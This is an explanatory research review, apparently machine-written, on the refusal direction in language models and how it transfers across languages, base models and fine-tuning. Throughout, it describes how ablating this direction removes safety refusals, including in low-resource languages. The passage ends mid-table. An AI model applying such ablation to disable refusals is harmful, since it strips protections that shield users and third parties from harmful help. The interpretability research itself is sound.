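# The refusal direction across languages, base models and fine-tuning

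## What a refusal direction is and how its transfer is tested

Chat language models answer most requests but refuse some, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A refusal direction is a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, on average, and influences whether the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that in many open models, one such direction strongly affects refusal. Removing it made the models answer requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

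Later studies have tested whether a direction computed from English requests also controls refusal in Thai or Tajik, whether it exists before safety training, and whether it remains after the model is trained further. These tests bear on the broader question of what safety training adds to a model that has already learned some notion of harm from its pretraining text.

### The residual stream, base models and post-training

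Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict which token comes next. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. For every token a transformer carries a long vector of numbers from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running vector is the residual stream, an idea that notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, trace to Anthropic's post on a mathematical framework for transformer circuits. Every layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write one layer's work as

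$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention step brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms the vector at that one position. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. Since layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, whatever an early layer writes along some direction can stay available to later layers, and this is why researchers look for directions at all. The vectors are long: 1,536 numbers per token in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion version.

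Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, puts supervised fine-tuning first. In this stage, the developer trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers of which people preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns those preferences and scores the assistant's answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Recent recipes often end with reinforcement learning in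 which a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful prompts paired with refusals, as Labunets (2026) describes in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. Any post-training stage may change how the model handles such prompts, so comparing a base model with a finished chat model cannot show which stage made the difference. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, therefore also examine intermediate models that have gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

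### Finding the direction and intervening on it

The standard method is difference in means. A researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt, and averages each set. The refusal direction is the vector from the harmless average to the harmful one:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

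Here $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The projection of an activation $x$, meaning how far it extends along the direction, is $\hat{r}^\top x$. Ablation deletes that part of the activation,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x$$

and addition puts more of it in, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Different layers and token positions give different candidate vectors, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts will always differ on average in some way, if only in vocabulary, so that difference alone doesn't justify calling a vector a refusal direction. Its effect on refusal does, but the selection establishes that effect only in the model and language used for the test.

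Researchers ablate the direction to test whether a model's refusals depend on it, and add it while the model processes harmless requests to test whether it is enough to trigger refusal. Arditi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) found that ablation stopped refusals and addition caused them in 13 popular open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, with little damage to other abilities. However, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablation lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8 in Gemma 2 9B and from 52.8 to 48.7 in Llama 3 8B.

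*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as controls when adding refusal directions to the residual stream. The rise in refusals is specific to the refusal directions, so it is not caused by just any disturbance of the residual stream.

Later work has cast doubt on the word "single" in the 2024 title. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones of them. A cone here contains every mixture, with non-negative weights, of a few mutually perpendicular directions, and the mixtures they sampled also affected refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone lost much of their effect as its dimension grew. Two languages could therefore yield different vectors from the same cone,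 so a low similarity between those vectors would be weak evidence that the model uses separate refusal mechanisms.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In an invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands, the average activation is (4, 3) on harmful English requests and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The English refusal direction is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). If a request produces the activation (5, 5), its projection on the English direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (4.2, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The projection of this remainder on the English direction is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

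The same operation moves both English averages to one point, (1.12, −0.84), so harmful and harmless requests no longer differ, on average, at this place in the network. If we instead add (3, 4) to the harmless average, (1, −1), we get the harmful average, (4, 3).

Suppose next that German requests give the direction (4, 3), also of length 5. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions and equals the inner product of their unit vectors. Here it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Ablating the German direction from (5, 5) leaves (−0.6, 0.8), whose projection on the English direction is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, down from 7. Ablating a direction computed only from German text has therefore removed 96% of the English signal.

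The gap between the two English averages is a steadier measure of ablation's effect than the loss in a single activation, which depends partly on where that activation lies. Along the English direction, the gap starts at 5. Ablating another direction whose cosine with the English one is $c$ shrinks it to $5(1 - c^2)$. With $c = 0.96$, the gap falls to 0.39, about 8% of its original size. Ablating one of two nearly parallel directions therefore nearly removes the other as well, so the ablation transfers. This calculation covers only the immediate effect at one layer. In the experiments, ablation acts at every layer, and later layers compute their outputs from a residual stream that has already changed.

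### Three meanings of "the same direction"

When researchers report the same refusal direction in two languages, or before and after training, they may mean any of three things: the two vectors point in similar directions, the vector from one setting still separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the other, or applying that vector in the other setting changes the model's behavior. These findings often occur together, so researchers may be tempted to measure one and assume the rest.

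Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets studies has 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.022 and a cosine of 0.3 is more than 13 standard deviations above chance. In 5,120 dimensions, it is 21 standard deviations above. A cosine of 0.3 therefore almost never arises by chance in these models, but the overlap is modest. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. Here that share is 9%, and the remaining 91% is perpendicular to it. By the formula in the worked example, ablating a direction at that angle would leave 91% of the gap between the averages in place.

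Chance is a lenient baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions, and two estimates from similar prompt sets can share components that reflect phrasing or topic rather than harm. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a cosine depends on a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but shrinking the second axis tenfold raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98. This matters little when comparing two languages at the same layer of one model, since both use the same axes. Comparisons across layers are less reliable. Comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version fall somewhere in between, because post-training starts from the base model's weights but can change how later layers use each dimension.

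How well a direction separates harmful from harmless requests depends on the gap between the two groups' average activations along it and the scatter within each group. In the worked example, the German averages lie 5 apart along the German direction and 4.8 apart along the English one. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.3, the German averages would lie only 1.5 apart along the English direction, but that could still be enough to sort requests almost without error if the activations within each group scattered very little. A direction can therefore pass this test even when its cosine with the German direction is so low that ablating it would have almost no effect.

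Passing the test also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) gives an example from outside refusal, about when a model calls an external tool. It extracted directions from Llama 3.1 70B by several methods, including a difference in means and a trained classifier. It then scored each direction on how well it separated steps with a tool call from steps without one, and on how well it changed the model's behaviour. The two scores diverged, so the direction that best separates the steps need not be the one that controls the behaviour.

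The causal test is the most demanding. The researcher takes a direction from the source setting, ablates or adds it in the target setting, and measures how often the model refuses or, equivalently, its compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests it answers. For base and post-trained versions of one model, forward transfer means using the base model's direction in the post-trained version, and backward transfer means the reverse. A success is fairly easy to interpret if random vectors have no comparable effect. A failure could mean that the target does not use this direction, or only that the source gave a poor estimate of it. To distinguish these, the researcher has to check that the direction works in the source setting and that the target responds to a direction extracted from the target itself.

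The angle between two directions only weakly predicts the result of this test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares 1,176 ordered pairs of steering vectors, which are directions that experimenters add to a model to change some behaviour, across four models. The rank correlation between the cosine of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour was 0.29. Using absolute values, it was 0.04, so the cosine partly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease, but told almost nothing about the size of the change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tests refusal specifically. Across three models, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal ranged from −0.02 to −0.10. These vectors represent many different behaviours, and the results do not overturn the arithmetic for directions with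 a cosine of 0.96, but they are a reason not to read much into a cosine of 0.3 or 0.5 on its own.

The result of testing a refusal direction can depend on whether it is added or ablated. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine between them was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Ablating the direction for safety refusals largely ended those refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. A likely reason is that several directions feed into one later decision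 to refuse, so adding any of them can trigger a refusal, while removing one leaves the others in place. If so, a successful addition is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a successful ablation.

Two directions can be perpendicular without being independent. Wollschläger and colleagues constructed a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because those layers mix directions that were separate in their input.

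### Three accounts of what safety training does

Arditi and colleagues asked in an appendix whether fine-tuning learns the refusal direction from scratch or uses something the base model already contains. Three answers have emerged since.

According to the strengthening account, pretraining produces a mechanism for refusing, and safety training strengthens it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Base LLMs refuse too* for two of the three base models they examined. The account is plausible because text on the internet contains many examples of people declining to do things.

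In the connection account, pretraining contributes less. The base model learns to distinguish harmful from harmless content, and safety training attaches a new response to that distinction. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) proposes a version in which early layers use ethical concepts from pretraining to separate malicious from normal inputs, alignment training links this separation in the middle layers to tokens with a positive or negative emotional tone, and later layers refine those into the first words of an acceptance or a refusal. The way researchers measure the refusal direction makes this account somewhat more plausible. In a chat model, the harmful prompts are mostly also the ones it refuses, so a difference in means mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, which may be two separate directions.

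On the construction account, safety training builds a new mechanism, whose shape reflects the training data. Labunets proposes how this could happen. Take a harmful prompt whose target refusal begins with the token $t$. At the last layer, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation is

$$g = Wp - w_t$$

where $W$ holds the output vectors of all tokens, $w_t$ is the output vector of $t$, and $p$ is the model's current set of predictions. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation toward $w_t$. If most refusals in the data open with the same words, the pushes from thousands of unrelated prompts share a direction, and the model can end up with one dominant refusal direction simply because its examples all begin with an apology. The effect passes through the model's weights before it shows up in earlier layers, and Labunets reports a partial match with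 the measured direction.

The accounts lead to different expectations in the three kinds of case.

| Account | Other languages | Base models | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | One mechanism serves many languages; where refusal is weak, the direction is there but less active | They refuse some harmful requests, and directions transfer both forward and backward | Changes how strongly harmful requests activate the direction more than where it points |
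| Connection | Harm registers wherever the model reads the language well, but refusal may be missing | Harmful and harmless requests are separable, but the base direction has little hold on refusal | Can loosen the link to refusal while the recognition of harm stays |
| Construction | Refusal reaches as far as the safety training generalises | The base direction differs from the later one, and forward transfer fails | Can rotate or overwrite the direction, depending on the new data |

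Some results fit every row. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that the direction transfers between languages when the model already refuses reliably in them. That transfer could come from an old refusal mechanism that many languages share, from a shared concept of harm, or from a new mechanism that takes its input from representations common to several languages. Languages in which refusal fails are more informative, because under the connection account the model should still separate harmful from harmless requests in them.

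Backward transfer by addition is similarly ambiguous. Adding a chat model's direction might make a base model refuse by activating a mechanism it already had, or merely by making an apology the most likely opening. Ablating the direction in a base model that refuses without intervention is a clearer test, because ablation can remove only what the base model was already using.

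## Fourteen languages: the English direction works in the others

Developers do most of their safety training in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the direction that controls refusal in English also controls it in other languages. They extracted the direction from English requests and ablated it while models responded to harmful requests in thirteen other languages. Refusals largely disappeared in nearly all of them.

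The paper distinguishes two hypotheses. The English-centred hypothesis is that the direction extracted from English also works in other languages. The universal hypothesis is that a direction extracted from any language the model handles well works about as well as the English one.

### The PolyRefuse prompts and the baselines

To compare the same requests across languages, Wang and colleagues translated the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used. The harmful requests came from three collections for testing safeguards (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts into German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, covers seven language families and seven writing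 systems. In each language, they computed the two averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, used a small validation set to choose the layer and token position, and tested the chosen direction on 572 harmful prompts.

The choice of layer and position relies on a refusal score, which looks only at the first token of the model's answer:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \; - \; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

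Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $R$ is a short list of tokens that typically begin the model's refusals in that language. Refusals tend to begin in the first person, so the list is "I" for English in Llama 3.1 and "Ich" for German. The score is positive when the tokens in $R$ have a total probability above one half. Wang and colleagues discarded candidates that changed the model's first-token predictions too much in general, then chose the remaining candidate whose ablation lowered this score most.

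For the final test they used WildGuard, an open classifier that detects when a model refuses a request. They first translated non-English requests and answers back into English, so the results for other languages depend on machine translation in both directions.

Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of the harmful requests in English, Llama 3.1 8B with 1.9% and Qwen 2.5 7B with 9.6%. Compliance was somewhat higher in most other languages. Llama complied with 25% of the requests in Japanese and 29% in Korean. Compliance was far higher in Yoruba than in any other language, at 56.6% for Gemma, 74.0% for Qwen and 82.9% for Llama. Yoruba is a West African language with about 47 million native speakers.

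### Ablating and adding the direction

Ablating the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language, in models of several sizes from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The models included some that had refused reliably in most languages, such as Gemma 2 9B. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%.

In English, ablating the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. This is evidence that the model did not stop refusing merely because deleting a direction from every layer had damaged it. Wang and colleagues also ablated two "random" vectors, after which Llama still refused 100% and 55% of the requests. These vectors are actually differences in means from other layers or token positions, so they may contain some of the refusal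 signal. The one that reduced refusal to 55% also lowered the score on a set of science exam questions from 52.4 to 32.8. The paper reports this control only for English.

To test whether the refusal direction is universal across languages, Wang and colleagues extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai and ablated each in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All three directions brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language they count as safety-aligned, which is all but Yoruba. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from about 58% to over 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly, though it did best in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

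Once the English direction had worked in German and Thai, the German and Thai directions were likely to work in English too. As in the worked example, the share of the gap that an ablation removes depends only on the cosine between the two directions, which is the same either way. The results for the German and Thai directions therefore add less to the English results than they may appear to. They also don't rule out a special role for English. If a model converts Thai text into something close to its internal representation of English, then the "Thai" direction is the English direction measured with Thai prompts.

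Adding the English, German or Thai direction instead reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages and models. Yoruba was again the exception. In Gemma, adding the English direction brought compliance to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither adding nor ablating a direction has much effect on refusal in a language that safety alignment did not cover. That conclusion is too strong for Gemma, which refused about 43% of the harmful Yoruba requests to begin with. Ablating the English direction lowered that rate by about 30 percentage points, so Gemma's Yoruba refusals depend heavily on the same direction as its English ones.

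*Turning the Spell Around* (2025), by a separate group, reports a similar result with Arabic. It describes a way to make models safer with a small edit to their weights, based on a vector from harmful and harmless prompts. Vectors from English and from Arabic each improved refusal in both languages, although the transfer was stronger in some models than in others.

### Parallel directions, uneven separation

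Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by the geometry of the activations. In a two-dimensional plot, the line from harmless to harmful requests runs in roughly the same direction in every language. They also computed the cosine between each language's refusal direction and the differences in means from other languages at every layer. The cosines are consistently high around the layer the direction was taken from, which is about layer 12 in Llama and somewhere between layers 15 and 23 in the other two models.

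Parallel directions explain why an ablation transfers, but they leave the uneven baselines unexplained. If German and Yoruba share a refusal direction, Llama ought to refuse in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests are less cleanly separated outside English, which makes the refusal signal weaker. They measure the separation with the silhouette score. For one activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette is

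$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a language is the average over all its activations. A score near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The table sets the scores of Wang and colleagues beside their compliance rates before any intervention.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: silhouette | Qwen 2.5 7B: compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette |
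|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 9.6% | 0.389 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 13.5% | 0.241 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 14.9% | 0.196 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 21.0% | 0.214 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 74.0% | 0.288 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. In Gemma, the other languages fit too: the lower a language's score, the more harmful requests the model answers. Llama doesn't follow this pattern. Its Yoruba score of 0.317 is well above its German score of 0.218, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Poor separation, at least as measured by the silhouette score, therefore can't fully explain why models fail to refuse in Yoruba.

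Wang and colleagues attribute the high Yoruba scores to the compactness of the harmful requests, which form a tight cluster and so raise the score even when that cluster lies close to the harmless one. Suppose, for example, that in one language two harmless requests have projections of 0 and 1 on the refusal direction, and two harmful ones have projections of 5 and 6. The silhouette is about 0.80. In a second language every distance is a tenth as large, so the projections are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The silhouette is still about 0.80, because it depends only on ratios of distances. But if later layers begin a refusal only when the projection passes 3, the model refuses both harmful requests in the first language and neither in the second. This kind of failure doesn't show up in the silhouette, but it can show up in the projections themselves, which later work measured in twenty-three languages.

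Another experiment in the paper suggests that an activation's position matters, not only how well the groups separate. Harmful requests that a model answers tend to lie between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it refuses. Wang and colleagues took the average difference between answered and refused harmful requests in six languages, not including Yoruba. When they subtracted this vector from the activations of answered requests, the models refused at least 75% of them in every language, and in several cases all of them. Adding it to the activations of refused requests made the models answer between 20% and 100% of them, depending on the model and language.

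The Yoruba geometry varies between models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeats the measurement in Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger model from the same family, and gets a silhouette score of 0.085 for Yoruba and 0.356 for English. The Yoruba direction in this model also diverges substantially from the English one. Both results support the original explanation more than the 7-billion-parameter model's results do. But the Yoruba score is 0.288 in the smaller model and 0.085 in the larger one on the same prompts, so any single score deserves little weight.

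### How far "universal" reaches

PolyRefuse uses translations of one set of English prompts for all fourteen languages, so a difference between German and Thai can't come from a difference in topics. But this also means that the study tests the same English-language selection of harms fourteen times. A set written in Thailand might include insults to the monarchy, which are a crime there but a minor matter in most other places. These experiments don't show whether refusing such a request would use the same direction.

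The translations also vary in quality. Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals. Dutch scored 91 out of 100, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72. Such a comparison tests whether the meaning roughly survives, as Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) note of their own similar scores in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. It doesn't test whether the wording is natural or whether the request seems equally harmful to a speaker of the language. Some of the compliance in Yoruba may therefore come from garbled requests whose harmful purpose is no longer clear.

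In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) address the problem of translated prompts by preparing each harmful prompt in two forms for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili: a literal translation that native speakers had corrected, and a version that native speakers had rewritten to fit local culture and usage. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction reappears in each form by projecting the harmful-minus-harmless vector of the African language onto the English one and dividing by the length of the English vector. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5 models, the result was below 10% for both forms in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27.3% for the literal prompts and 27.7% for the rewritten ones.

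Literal and local wording thus gave similar results in these languages, so literal translation alone does not explain the low overlap with English. However, Oppong and colleagues computed both the literal and rewritten vectors by subtracting the same harmless average, which raises the cosines of 0.95 or more that they report between them. They also ablated nothing, so the study shows low similarity to the English direction but doesn't test whether that direction transfers. Developers did not explicitly align these models in any of the four languages, and it is still unknown what locally written prompts would show in German or Thai, where the models do mostly refuse.

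A filtering step narrows the claim further. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful prompts that the model did not tend to refuse, which were those with a negative refusal score. This was sensible because such prompts would dilute the signal, but it means that the Thai direction comes from Thai requests that already trigger refusal. The experiments show that when a model refuses in Thai, it uses nearly the same direction as in English. They provide much less evidence about the Thai requests that it answers. The filter doesn't weaken the ablation results, because the test set keeps all 572 prompts in every language.

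The filter may also have left too little data for Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues' extended version of PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. If Llama refuses 17% of them, as it does in the Yoruba test set, only about 44 would pass the filter, far fewer than the 128 the method calls for. The true number could be higher, because the first-token score and WildGuard sometimes give different results. Still, the Yoruba direction may transfer poorly partly because it was poorly estimated, and not only because Yoruba lacks a refusal mechanism in the model.

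The label "safety-aligned" is also loosely defined. Wang and colleagues apply it to languages with stable and robust refusals but give no threshold, though their table of baselines highlights every compliance rate above 10%. If 10% is the cutoff, Qwen 2.5 7B is safety-aligned only in English, Spanish, Italian and Russian. German, Chinese and Thai, which supplied the directions for the main test of universality, all exceed it, at 13.5%, 14.9% and 21.0%. The choice of judge does not explain the high Thai rate, since Aziz and colleagues ran the same prompts with a different judge and found that Qwen refused 81.5% of them and so answered nearly a fifth.

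This makes the paper's title less exact but the finding arguably stronger, because a direction can work in all the other languages even when it comes from one in which the model complies with a fifth of harmful requests. The sample can't show where transfer begins to fail, because among the three main models no language falls between Korean in Llama, at 29% compliance, and Yoruba in Gemma, at 57%. Yoruba is also the only one of the fourteen languages with clearly scarce resources for language technology, which is why *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

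Refusal rates in Yoruba partly reflect a model's trouble with the language, and the exact compliance rates depend a good deal on who does the scoring. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals had little to do with harm. Gemma did better, refusing 66.6% of harmful requests and 30.4% of harmless ones. That 66.6% is 23 points above the refusal rate that Wang and colleagues' figures imply for the same model. Part of the gap probably comes from the judge, since a human check found that it tends to count too many answers as refusals.

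A model that complies after ablation doesn't always give harmful help. In one Korean example, Gemma accepted a request for a campaign to demean people, but then planned one that encouraged a positive view of them. Wang and colleagues say such answers are a fairly small part of the total.

### Concepts that several languages share

There is good evidence that models share concepts across languages rather than keeping a separate store for each, which makes transfer between languages less surprising. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this by copying activations from one translation task into another. In one experiment, Llama 2 7B processed a prompt to translate a word such as "book" from German to Italian, and another to translate a word such as "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt,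 at one layer, to the same place in the second.

The effect depended on the layer. Copying at layers 0 to 11 still led the model to produce the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it tended to produce the Italian word for "lemon", and at later layers the Italian word for "book". The output language had entered the residual stream before the concept, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

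This left open whether the concept was tied to a language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept across several source languages and inserted the average. The model then translated the word better than before, whereas averaging should have made the translation worse if each language had its own version of "book". The result held in six other models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 70B.

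Grammar shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. The researchers trained classifiers to detect properties such as plural number or past tense, then identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Ablating the features that at least two languages shared lowered the average performance of the Llama 3 classifiers to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%.

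Steering can also carry over between languages, which makes shared representations more relevant to refusal. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning similarly across languages, and that interventions based on English can steer the model while it processes another language. Anthropic found in 2025 that its Claude models use the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, and that larger models share more features across languages.

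Shared representations don't seem to require English as an intermediary, though it may act as one in many models because it makes up most of their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that shared representations formed even when no language dominated. If that holds for refusal, a direction common to many languages need not originate in English.

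Much of this evidence comes from base models, which had learned representations shared across languages before anyone trained them to refuse. Safety training in English could affect other languages because it acts on these shared representations. This would explain the transfer that Wang and colleagues found, and no special mechanism for multilingual refusal would be needed.

The sharing is incomplete, however, and a concept common to two languages can still carry traces of both. *Double Trouble* (2026) used 40 models to compare bilingual models, each trained on English and one of eight other languages, with matched models trained only on English. In all 32 comparisons, the second language shifted the positions of English concepts more than a different random starting point did.

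A shared direction does not guarantee equal safety either. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used direct preference optimization on a dataset in 12 European languages to train models to refuse. Training in English alone was not enough to make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm, whereas training on several languages could improve safety without lowering general performance. The English direction should transfer well to most of these languages. A model can have one refusal direction for all of them and still need examples in each language before harmful requests activate it strongly enough.

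## Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik: where transfer becomes one-sided

The fourteen-language study included only one language, Yoruba, in which models answered most harmful requests. Anastasiia Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, from October 2026, adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik the model answers nearly everything, and transfer becomes one-sided. Ablating the English direction removes most of the few refusals there. Ablating a Bashkir or Tajik direction has much less effect in English, and it doesn't reduce refusals even in the language it came from.

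Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers, mainly in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan, and Tajik is a close relative of Persian with 8.4 million. A common scale ranks languages from 0 to 5 by their resources for language technology. Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba in class 2. Belarusian is in class 3, a level that Thai already represents in these tests.

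Ivanova translated the PolyRefuse prompts with Google's translation service and repeated Wang and colleagues' method on Qwen 2.5 14B. Ivanova, who is fluent in Russian and has some background in Turkish and Farsi but no native knowledge of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, then reviewed the translations. The check was weakest for Bashkir, so mistranslated prompts may explain some of the odd results in that language.

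### The ceiling problem

Before any intervention, Qwen complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. As before, an answer counts as compliant if WildGuard detected no refusal. In Belarusian, a separate attack success rate was 16%, which suggests that about a third of the "compliant" answers gave no real help.

Such high baselines leave little room for an ablation to show an effect. An ablation that ended every refusal would raise compliance by 95 percentage points in English but by only 12 in Bashkir. A high compliance rate after ablation also doesn't show that the ablation worked. With the Tajik direction ablated, the model complies with 92.0% of the Tajik requests, the same rate as before.

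Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the available room an ablation uses up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

The normalised effect is the rise in compliance rate divided by the largest rise possible. Ablating the English direction raises Belarusian compliance from 0.247 to 0.998, so the normalised effect is 0.751 / 0.753, or about 1.0. In Bashkir, the same ablation raises compliance from 0.879 to 0.977. This gain is less than 10 percentage points, but the normalised effect is 0.098 / 0.121, or 0.81.

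Ablating the Bashkir direction in Bashkir lowers compliance from 0.879 to 0.722. This is a change of −0.157 against a maximum possible gain of 0.121, a ratio of −1.30. On 572 test prompts, refusals rose from about 69 to 159. This may be because ablation sets the projection to zero, not to the harmless average. If Bashkir activations normally have negative projections on this direction, setting them to zero moves them toward the harmful end. Alternatively, the direction may carry information that the model needs to process Bashkir, so that ablating it produces more replies such as "I don't understand", which can count as refusals.

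Negative values also look larger in magnitude when the baseline is high, because the denominator is small. The same fall of 15.7 points would give an effect of only −0.21 in Belarusian.

### Which directions work in which languages

The table gives the compliance rate after each ablation, with the normalised effect in brackets.

| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
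|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
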